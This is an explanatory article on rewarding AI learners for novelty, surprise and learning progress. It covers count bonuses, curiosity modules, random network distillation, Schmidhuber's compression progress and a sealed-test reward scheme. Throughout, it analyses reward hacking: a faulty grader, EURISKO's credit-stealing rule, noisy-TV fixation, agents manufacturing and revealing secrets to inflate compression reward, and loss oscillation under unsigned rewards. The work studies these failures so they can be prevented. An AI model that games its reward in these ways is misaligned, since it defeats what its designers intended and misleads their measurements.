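# Rewarding AI systems for their own associations and discoveries

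## Reward, learning and what counts as an association

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training procedure then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The program's builders usually tie the reward to a task they want done, such as winning at backgammon. They can also reward events in the program's own learning, such as meeting something unfamiliar, predicting an outcome wrongly, or connecting two ideas. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this practice to AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that searched for mathematical ideas using rules about what counts as interesting, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on artificial curiosity.

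### The reinforcement learning loop

Murphy's (2024) textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning* starts with an agent (the learner) and an environment (whatever the agent acts on). The agent keeps a state, its summary of the situation so far. Its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network, turns the state into an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A learning algorithm uses these numbers to change the policy, and the loop starts again. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word.

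A reward carries less information than a correction. It scores the action without showing which action would have been better, so the learner has to find out by trying others.

One action can pay off much later, which is why training aims at more than the next reward. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run and shrinks the later ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) writes it as

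G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the only reward in a run is a 1 for the fourteenth action. With γ = 0.9 it adds 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, to the return. With γ = 0.99 it adds about 0.88, so a higher discount factor makes for a more patient learner.

The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways a run might go. If a policy reaches that fourteenth-step reward in one run out of ten and otherwise gets nothing, its value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.025. A policy that never reaches the reward has a value of zero, and its runs provide no information about how to do better. Much of the interest in other sources of reward comes from this problem.

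### Reward from inside the learner

In the usual diagram of the loop, the environment contains a "critic", which turns states into rewards for the agent. Barto, Singh and Chentanez split this environment in two in their 2004 paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. The external environment is the world outside the animal or robot, and the internal environment is everything inside it except the part that learns from reward. They put the critic in the internal environment, so a pat on the head becomes a reward only when the critic converts it into one. In this sense, they wrote, "all reward is intrinsic", and what psychologists call extrinsic reward is the portion that external events trigger directly.

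A critic inside the learner can read the learner's memory, predictions and current policy. Whether an event is surprising depends on what the learner expected, so only a critic with access to those expectations can reward surprise. Barto's later chapter also allows internal activity alone to trigger reward signals, "such as entertaining a thought or recalling a memory". None of this requires changing the learning algorithm, which works on whatever number it receives as reward.

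If all reward is intrinsic in this sense, the word no longer distinguishes one kind of reward from another, so a second distinction is needed. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek call a reward extrinsic if its function is specific to one problem, and intrinsic if its designers meant it to help with a wide class of problems. Barto later abandoned the sharp division and described a continuum. For AI systems, a workable division is between task reward, given for doing what the designers want done, and intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the learner's own novelty, surprise, learning or ideas. The two overlap when the designers want ideas, as with a system that proposes scientific hypotheses.

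Barto places the critic outside the part that learns, which also matters for safety because it keeps the learner from fully controlling its own reward. Programmers have to enforce that separation, and they have sometimes failed. In Lenat's later program EURISKO, one rule raised its own score by taking credit for other rules' work.

Barto, Singh and Chentanez tried their scheme in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off. Kicking the ball into the bell rings it. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing, and getting there from scratch takes fourteen actions. The programmers decided in advance that changes in light and sound would count as notable events. The companion paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in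 *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the algorithm. The first time a notable event occurs, the program starts to build a reusable skill for bringing it about, together with a model that predicts when the skill will succeed. From then on the event earns

intrinsic reward = constant × (1 − the model's prediction of the event).

If the model gives the light a probability of 0.2 and the light comes on, the reward is 0.8 times the constant. If practice raises the prediction to 0.95, the reward falls to 0.05 times the constant. The reward for the light therefore fades as the learner masters the switch, and the learner shifts to events it predicts badly. The program adds this reward to any task reward when it updates the values that guide its actions. In the experiment, the learner mastered the light first, then the harder events that depend on it. When the researchers added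 a task reward for making the monkey cry out, the learner with intrinsic reward needed far fewer steps between successes than one with task reward alone, averaged over 100 repetitions.

That comparison changed two things at once, because the learner with intrinsic reward also had the skills. Barto and Şimşek later separated them by adding a learner that built skills but received no intrinsic reward. The skills accounted for the large gain. Intrinsic reward added little, and weighting it heavily slowed learning, partly because the learner kept repeating actions long after they stopped being rewarded. A second version, which rewarded improvements in the skill models, helped early in training but distracted the learner later. Barto and Şimşek argued that intrinsic reward shouldn't be judged on a single task, since it should build skills for many future tasks. That is a fair point about the aim,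 but their experiment did not test it.

### What counts as an association

The playroom learner associates events it observes, such as the switch with the light or the ball with the bell. A language model associates concepts when it writes, for example, that a method from one branch of mathematics should solve a problem in another. Its reward comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that turns an output into a number. People use the word "association" for both, which makes it easy to slip into talking about discovery.

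To be a discovery, a link must also be new to the learner and hold when somebody or something checks it.

Two events can occur together by accident. If the playroom learner presses the blue block and happens to kick the ball into the bell a moment before the music starts, its records fit the false theory that the bell starts the music. Trying again would expose the mistake, and this is easy in a simulated world. A learner that predicts what comes next also gets a rough check as it runs, because a false link keeps producing wrong predictions.

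Text gives no such resistance. A false sentence linking two concepts reads as smoothly as a true one, and a model can write thousands more that build on it without meeting a contradiction. The sentence is tested only if the grader arranges it, for example by running the experiment or passing the argument to a proof checker. Even a true sentence doesn't count as the model's own association if the model is repeating a link from its training data.

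"Rewarding a system for its associations" may therefore mean rewarding links between events, links between concepts in text, or links that have passed a check. The reward follows discovery only in the last case, and only as reliably as the check identifies discoveries. It is also much easier to find something new to the learner than something new to science. A program that works out what a switch does has discovered something new to it, even though its programmers wired the switch.

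### One update, worked through

Suppose a language model has read a description of the playroom and has to name the object that starts the music. It has three candidate associations: the blue block, the red block and the bell. At the start it gives each a probability of 1/3. The grader gives a reward of 1 for the blue block and 0 for the others.

Assume that the policy is a softmax, which means that each candidate has a score, and its probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. Equal probabilities correspond to equal scores, so set them all to 0. For a single choice of this kind, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected policy-gradient update, the one that moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward fastest:

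change in score = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

The bracket compares the reward with what the policy earns on average, a difference closely related to what neuroscientists call a reward prediction error. Here the average is 1/3. With a step size of 1:

| Candidate | Reward | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue block | 1 | 1/3 × (1 − 1/3) = +2/9 | about 0.41 |
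| Red block | 0 | 1/3 × (0 − 1/3) = −1/9 | about 0.29 |
| Bell | 0 | 1/3 × (0 − 1/3) = −1/9 | about 0.29 |

A second step raises the blue block's probability to about 0.50. Mei and colleagues prove that, with equal starting probabilities and a step size of 2/5, the best-rewarded candidate becomes more probable at every step. After t steps, the policy's average reward is at most 5K²/t below the maximum, where K is the number of candidates. For three candidates, the gap is therefore at most 0.01 after 4,500 steps.

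In practice a learner rarely computes the expected step, because that requires knowing the reward of every candidate. It tries one candidate and updates on the result, as in the gradient bandit algorithm that *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses. One time in three, the model names the blue block, and that candidate's probability rises to about 0.58. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the scores stay the same. The average change in the scores is the same as in the table.

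The update uses a probability, a reward and an average reward, with no term for whether the association is true. If the red block gets the reward of 1, its probability rises to 0.41 by the same arithmetic, even though the red block turns the music off. The convergence proof also applies in this case, because "best" in the theorem means best rewarded. Any connection between training and truth therefore has to come from how the grader assigns rewards.

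The formula also shows why new associations are hard to train. A candidate's score changes in proportion to its current probability. If the blue block had started at 0.01, with the rest split evenly between the other two, one step would have raised it only to about 0.0101. An association that is new to a learner is quite likely one that its policy seldom produces, so a reward given only for a finished discovery has very little effect at first.

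### When the reward and its purpose come apart

One response to that problem is reward shaping, which adds rewards to the task reward to guide the learner and speed up learning. The introductory survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts intrinsic rewards in general as shaping. But Barto and Şimşek warned that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem", and that a learner may pursue them at the expense of the task. Calling them shaping can obscure this by suggesting that the task is unchanged.

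Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose for which the designers chose it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this idea to single updates. An update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the reward the learner trains on but lowers it under the reward the designers intended, which the learner never sees. The playroom example with the faulty grader meets this definition after one step. If the designers want the true answer and the grader rewards the red block, the training return rises from 0.33 to 0.41 while the intended return falls from 0.33 to 0.29. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines whether a given pair of reward functions allows such a divergence at all.

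The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The number of unusual word pairings in an essay might be a tolerable sign of original thinking if the writer doesn't know they are being counted. Rewarding an AI system for that number makes unusual pairings more probable, including meaningless ones.

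## Rewarding novelty and surprise

### The creative porpoise

Animal trainers faced the problem of rewarding novelty before programmers did. In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, showed audiences how to teach a dolphin a new movement by blowing a whistle while she made it, then giving her a fish. They put on four shows a day and wanted a different movement for each. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, recount how Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, began to make up her own movements. She rolled onto her back and coasted across the tank with her tail in the air. Over the next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt with her dorsal fin.

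Karen Pryor and her colleagues Haag and O'Reilly then tried to produce the effect on purpose with a younger dolphin, Hou, and published the result in 1969 as "The Creative Porpoise". They planned to reward a new type of movement in every session. The trainer had to decide on the spot whether a movement was novel. The team defined a novel movement as "any movement that was not part of the normal swimming action of the animal". Two other people watched, one from below through the glass wall of the tank.

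The trainers could not always follow the plan, because they sometimes had to reward old movements to keep Hou responding. Early on, when they stopped rewarding her for leaping, she repeated one looping leap 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. On the sixteenth day she suddenly became very active and performed 44 mid-air flips and three other movements that nobody had seen from her before. Training ended after 33 sessions because Hou's movements had become so complex that the trainers struggled to tell them apart.

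It is less clear that rewarding novelty caused the novelty. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examined the 1969 report and judged that conclusion questionable. A finding in the review by Pryor and Chase could also explain the novelty. Animals vary their behaviour more when familiar rewards stop, and a rule that rewards only new movements stops rewarding all the old ones.

Pryor and Chase also describe a 1997 experiment in which a computer did the judging. Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland gave budgerigars food only for a call that differed enough from up to three previous calls. Most of the birds modified and recombined calls they already had, but one instead met the requirement by pecking the chamber wall. Pryor and Chase count this as truly novel behaviour. An AI researcher might call it reward hacking. Which description fits depends on what the experimenters wanted from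 the birds. Dolphin trainers have since closed a similar loophole. The test criteria in *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* excluded chains of movements that began with one the animal had already used.

### Counting visits

A program needs a rule for novelty that does without a trainer's eye. The simplest rule keeps a tally of how often the learner has been in each state and pays

bonus = β / √N

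where N is the number of visits and β is a constant. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain the square root: a learner's uncertainty about a state shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. A bonus of β/N would fall faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus that small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the learner explores too little.

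Counting stops working when the states are images. If one car on a game screen moves by a pixel, the screen is a new state, so nearly every count is zero and everything looks equally novel. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens so far. They note the probability ρ of the current screen, train the model on that screen once, and note the new probability ρ′. If the model were a plain tally over n screens, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

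N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.01. If seeing the screen once more raises the probability to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. A screen the learner has never seen can still have a pseudo-count well above zero if it resembles screens the learner has seen.

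The researchers tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, but was only a fraction of it. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for comparing how familiar events are than for measuring how many times they have happened.

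Their main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys and crosses rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. The agent earned a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count, so it got 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, it consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points.

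The method assumes that training on a screen never lowers the probability the model assigns to it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the original simple model with a neural network, adds that the model's rate of learning has to decay over time. The bonus also depends on how similar the model treats different screens as being. If the model barely distinguishes a screen with a key from the same screen without one, the bonus for finding the key will be very small.

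### Surprise as a reward

A learner can know a room by sight and still be wrong about what its actions do there. A prediction-error bonus rewards that kind of ignorance. The playroom learner of Barto and colleagues already earned reward for events it predicted badly, but its programmers had listed the notable events in advance. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, did without the list. Their intrinsic curiosity module works directly from a game's images, in four steps:

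1. An encoder network turns the screen before an action and the screen after it into two lists of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and predicts which action the agent chose. Errors in this prediction train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the features of the earlier screen, together with the action, and predicts the features of the later screen.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the forward model's error:

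reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling constant, and the squared double bars mean that the program squares the error on each feature and adds the results. Suppose a module has two features and η = 1. If it predicts (0.2, 0.8) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.5), the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, and the reward is half their sum, 0.125. If training moves the prediction to (0.5, 0.5), the reward falls to 0.005.

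The inverse model is there because most of what changes on a screen may not matter. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would keep failing and earning reward for as long as it watched the tree. The leaves' movement doesn't help the inverse model infer which action the agent took, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it, and anything the features leave out can't cause a prediction error.

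In a nine-room maze built on the game *Doom*, the agent earned a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. When it started 270 steps away by the best route, the standard learning algorithm never found the vest, while the same algorithm with the curiosity module always did. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times. A version that predicted pixels never succeeded from that distance. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying limited it to a part of the game it could already predict.

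In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a network with random, fixed weights. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

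These results somewhat overstate the value of curiosity. As Burda and colleagues acknowledge, game designers lay out levels so that new sights and points tend to come together. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

### Predicting a random network

Random features had worked almost as well as learned ones, and later the same year the OpenAI group built a simpler bonus on random networks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing in particular. The predictor network learns to produce the same list from the same screen, training only on screens the agent has met. The bonus is the predictor's remaining error:

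bonus = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small on familiar screens, which it has trained on, and large on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus measures novelty without a tally or a density model. The bonus could fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every input, including those it had never seen. The researchers checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and the error on new images of that digit fell only as the number of examples rose.

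They compared this bonus with no bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, on six Atari games where rewards are rare. The scores are averages at the end of training:

| Game | Random network bonus | No bonus | Next-screen error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
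| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was the first above the human average without demonstrations by human players or access to the game's internal state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms. But most of these experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count run that scored 6,600 points, so part of the improvement came from longer training. The bonus made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and on *Pitfall!* no agent found any positive reward.

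In the same paper, Burda and colleagues report that once an agent given the bonus had collected the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. They suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to get into, and so are rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones. The bonus was also poor at encouraging long plans. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward, and it only rarely stumbled on this strategy.

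### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus is supposed to disappear as the learner learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires an exploration bonus to fade to zero once the learner understands how its surroundings behave. Randomness can keep a prediction-error bonus from fading. Suppose a screen shows black or white with equal probability, coded as 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever has a return of 25. Finding the vest in the maze has a return of at most 1, so unless the designers scale the bonus down, the agent gets a higher return by watching the screen.

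Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes it as a confusion of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more experience can remove, while aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the world itself, which remains however much the system learns. Either kind can cause a large error, and the error alone doesn't show which one did.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their large-scale study. They placed a reward of 1 in the farthest room of a nine-room maze. An agent without curiosity never reached it, while a curious agent typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both inverse-model features and random features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently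 when trained for long enough.

They had to build that maze because they had not seen the problem in ordinary games, but it turned up a few months later in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To stop agents from memorising fixed sequences of moves, the researchers made the game repeat the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen kept going back and forth between two rooms, so it scored 400, far below the agent with no bonus.

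Learned features are one way to fix this. Pathak and colleagues had tested theirs by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and the curiosity module still reached the vest every time, while the pixel version did much worse. But the fix depends on the noise being unrelated to the agent's actions. With Burda's television, the agent held the remote control. A change of channel was therefore good evidence of which action the agent had taken, so the encoder was trained to represent the screen. Inverse-model features can also leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect.

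In random network distillation, a predictor learns to match the output of a fixed target network. The target gives the same output whenever it receives the same screen, so randomness in what happens next doesn't add to the prediction error. This solves the problem of noise only if the noise produces a limited number of images. The predictor can learn the images from a television with thirty channels, but it keeps making errors on static because static is different every time. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes this failure in a setting where random parts of the environment keep giving a predictor new inputs.

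A more direct fix is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and leave that part out of the reward. For the black-and-white screen, an agent that has learned to expect a squared error of 0.25 would earn nothing when it gets one. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this type of agent in a small grid world where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The noise made an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visit far fewer states, but it barely affected the noise-estimating agent. Without the noise, the two explored about equally well. The researchers had tuned the agents for performance both with and without the noise, but designers usually have less warning that such noise will appear. The method also assumes that the agent can tell noise from difficulty. If something is learnable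 but hard, prediction errors stay high for a long time, and the agent may treat it as noise.

*Curiosity-Critic* keeps the prediction error but measures it against a baseline that a second network, the critic, learns during training. The reward is then for improvement in error, an older idea that goes back to Schmidhuber. In the paper's noisy test environment, the measure is how wrong the learner's model of the world still is, so lower is better:

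- An agent moving at random brought the error down to 2.35 after 35,000 steps.
- An agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely.
- An agent using Schmidhuber's 1991 rule, which rewards the fall in error after a single update, ended at 2.94, worse than random movement.
- The best method without a critic reached 2.22.

With the critic, the error fell below 3.0 before step 13,400, more than 21,000 steps sooner than under Schmidhuber's rule. The gain in speed is large, but Schmidhuber's rule is a weak comparison, since random movement also ends well below 3.0. It is more striking that the other methods gained so little over random movement, since an error of 2.22 is within the spread of the random runs (±0.38). Using the critic also assumes that it can learn a sound baseline while the world model is still changing.

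### Losing track of promising places

A bonus that fades as intended can also lead an agent to abandon areas it has not finished exploring, a problem that *Go-Explore* (2019) calls detachment. For example, an agent that starts between two long corridors might explore half of the left one, then happen to turn right and explore that corridor to the end. The unexplored half of the left corridor would still earn a bonus, but the route to it is now familiar and earns almost nothing. The network may also have forgotten how to get there, since training on new experience can overwrite old skills. Slowly restoring the faded bonuses may not help, because the agent can repeat the same fruitless sequence indefinitely.

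Pathak and colleagues had found a related failure in *Super Mario Bros.* They trained an agent on the first level, then continued training it on the third with curiosity as its only reward. It soon reached a point it could not get past. Everything before that point was familiar, so the reward dropped almost to zero and the policy gradually got worse. The further training reduced the average distance the agent covered from 319 to 98.

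Even an agent that remembers a promising place may fail to return to it, because the random actions that help it explore also knock it off course. If 1% of its actions are random, it completes a 350-step route without a random action only about 3% of the time. *Go-Explore* calls this problem derailment. To avoid it, the agent keeps an archive of promising states, returns to one of them, and starts exploring only once it is there.

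*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that this family of algorithms solved every Atari game on which earlier algorithms had failed to beat humans, and improved scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* by orders of magnitude. The archive requires the agent to be able to return to a stored state. In a simulator this can be as easy as loading a saved game, but a robot would have to find its own way back.

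## Rewarding learning progress

Novelty and prediction-error bonuses reward a learner for not knowing something. If the learner can never learn it, as with static on a television, the reward may never run out. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the learner only when its predictions improve, so it gets no reward where they are already perfect or can't get better.

### Schmidhuber's proposal

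Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, divides the agent into four parts:

1. A world model predicts or compresses everything the agent has done and observed.
2. A learning algorithm keeps improving the model.
3. An intrinsic reward measures how much the model has just improved.
4. A reward optimizer, which is a separate reinforcement learner, chooses the actions that it expects to bring more of this reward.

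He illustrates the division with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds random noise. Only opening a red box improves the model and earns a reward, so the optimizer can learn to open the next red box even though the pattern inside is new.

Schmidhuber usually measures the improvement in bits. A model that predicts well can compress well, because it can give short codes to the events it expects. An event with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to record, and one with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits. His earlier essay *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) uses the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that saves recording the path of every falling apple separately. He reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving of this kind.

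The reward at each step is then

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

where both models have to encode the same history, including the latest observation. The count includes the length of the model itself. Otherwise a model could appear to improve by storing a copy of everything that had happened.

A false association, such as the playroom learner's theory that the bell starts the music, requires extra bits whenever its prediction fails, so the learner earns a reward for dropping it.

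Suppose an agent can look at either a learnable pattern or a screen that shows one of eight symbols at random. The loss is the average number of bits the agent's model uses to encode each new observation. For the screen, the loss can't fall below 3 bits, because that is what it takes to encode one of eight equally likely symbols.

| Time | Loss on pattern | Reward for progress | Loss on noise | Reward for progress |
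|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| After 1 lesson | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| After 2 lessons | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| After 3 lessons | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 |

If the reward were the loss itself, the agent would earn 3.0 for every look at the screen and at most 2.0 for the pattern, so it would choose the screen from the start. With a reward for progress, it chooses the pattern and has a reason to move on once the gains become small.

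The rule has some practical weaknesses. A pattern that is too hard for the learning algorithm brings no more reward than noise, so the agent will give up on it, which Schmidhuber accepts. Re-scoring the whole history with two models also takes more compute as the history grows, and he notes that the working versions up to 2010 used only parts of it. A fall in loss after a single update is small and hard to tell apart from chance fluctuations, which may be one reason why his 1991 rule did worse than random movement in the *Curiosity-Critic* experiment.

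Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues adapted the idea for robots in the 2000s. Their robot sorts its experiences into groups of similar situations and tracks its prediction errors in each group separately. It favours the group in which its errors are falling fastest. Without the groups, a robot's average error would fall when it switched from a hard activity to an easy one, even if it had learned nothing.

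In all these versions the reward comes after the learning, so the agent still has to guess where it will make progress next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define interestingness as this guess and ask when past progress is a good guide to future progress. They conclude that past progress can be a good guide in theory, but whether it is depends heavily on what kinds of objects the world contains.

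### Manufactured secrets

An agent rewarded for compressing its observations could also earn reward by creating puzzles for itself and then looking up the answers. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits this objection to Steve Rayhawk, who raised it privately with Looks the year before.

Rayhawk's thought experiment uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a small random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The agent generates 2ⁿ bits from an n-bit seed that it has not yet read. It can't find a pattern in the sequence, so storing the sequence takes about 2ⁿ bits. Once the agent reads the seed, it can store the seed and the generator's code instead. With a 30-bit seed, this reduces the storage needed by about a billion bits. The agent can get as much reward as it likes by choosing a larger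 n. Looks remarks that "such compression progress would be very uninteresting to most people".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the same point with encryption. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art and science (The New Atlantis, 2009). By his own later account, Yudkowsky told Schmidhuber in the question session that an AI with this goal would do best to build something that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. What had looked like noise would then compress to a simple repeating stream.

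The agent in these examples has not tampered with the measurement. Its description of its history does get shorter, and the link between the key and the data is new to it and holds whenever anyone checks. By those standards the link is a discovery, but the agent set up the secret itself, and the answer is useless.

Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent scores a description. If the score counts only program length and ignores running time, the agent never needed the seed, because a short program could try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence. If the score also includes a small penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time, learning the seed saves at most about log n bits. For a 30-bit seed that is roughly 5 bits, compared with a billion in the original example.

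This answer works for an ideal agent with time to try every seed, but Schmidhuber's principle is for agents with limited computing power, and the trick works on them. Looks therefore suggests weighting the data in advance, so that an agent is rewarded for compressing images of faces or the knowledge in books, but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. It also loses much of the principle's original appeal, because the designers now have to specify what is worth knowing.

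### Scoring progress on a hidden test

In their June preprint *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) change the data used to measure improvement. The agent may choose what it trains on, but the reward comes from a fixed test that it can't see, alter or select. If L₀ is the model's loss on the hidden test at the start and L₁ is its loss after one round of training, the first reward is L₀ − L₁. The reward is signed, so it is negative if the model gets worse.

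Over three rounds the rewards add up to

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

When the rewards are added up, every loss except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of rounds. In the worked example, the rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 add up to 1.3, which is the fall from 2.0 to 0.7. If the loss had instead gone from 2.0 to 1.2, up to 1.5 and then down to 0.7, the rewards would have been 0.8, −0.3 and 0.8, which also add up to 1.3.

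The agent therefore can't keep collecting reward while its performance on the test stays the same. If the loss has a lowest possible value, the total reward is limited too. For example, an agent that starts with a loss of 3.4 on the eight random symbols can earn 0.4 by learning that they are equally likely, which brings the loss to its minimum of 3. After that, it can't earn any more reward from the noise.

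The theorem uses the sum of rewards without a discount factor. With discounting, the total no longer equals the net improvement, but the agent still has no reason to forget things in order to relearn them. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9 and a model can cut its loss from 1.5 to 1.0, learning once and keeping the knowledge has a return of 0.5, compared with about 0.26 for alternating between learning and forgetting.

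A hidden test also keeps the agent from earning reward for a manufactured secret, unless the test contains the encrypted data. Revealing the key would shorten the agent's own history without improving its test score. But a real discovery about something outside the test earns nothing either. Like Looks's weights, the test requires designers to decide beforehand what the agent should know. Mittal and Gupta say their theorem can't guarantee that the test covers everything the designers care about.

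In practice a test has a limited number of questions, and a model may score better or worse on them than it would on all possible questions. Let Δ be the largest such gap for any model that the agent could turn into. Then

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

because only two measurements survive the cancelling. The first can make the starting model look worse than it is by at most Δ, and the last can make the final model look better by at most Δ. If the true loss falls from 2.0 to 0.7 and Δ is 0.1, the agent earns at most 1.5 for an improvement of 1.3, whether it trains for ten rounds or ten million.

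For N possible models and n independently sampled questions, with losses between 0 and R, Mittal and Gupta use a standard bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

For a thousand models with losses of up to 4.6, a test with 512 questions guarantees with 95% probability only that Δ is below about 0.47. Making the test a hundred times longer lowers this bound to about 0.047. In the experiments, the gap shrank at close to the rate in the formula, although the bound was much looser than necessary.

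A large neural network is a harder case because it can become any of an enormous number of models. If it can memorize the test, the inequality still holds, but Δ is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### How the guarantee breaks

The argument depends on the losses cancelling, the test staying fixed and the agent being unable to memorize the test. For each condition, Mittal and Gupta construct a case in which it fails and run that case 20 times.

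A designer might reward progress without penalizing setbacks, for example to avoid discouraging exploration. But a model whose loss swings between 1.0 and 1.5 would then earn 0.5 each time the loss fell and lose nothing when it rose. After a hundred cycles, it would have earned 50 without any net progress. In the experiment, this kind of reward added up to 1.42 on average, even though the model's test performance had become slightly worse. The signed reward, which also counts setbacks, came to −0.07, correctly reflecting the decline.

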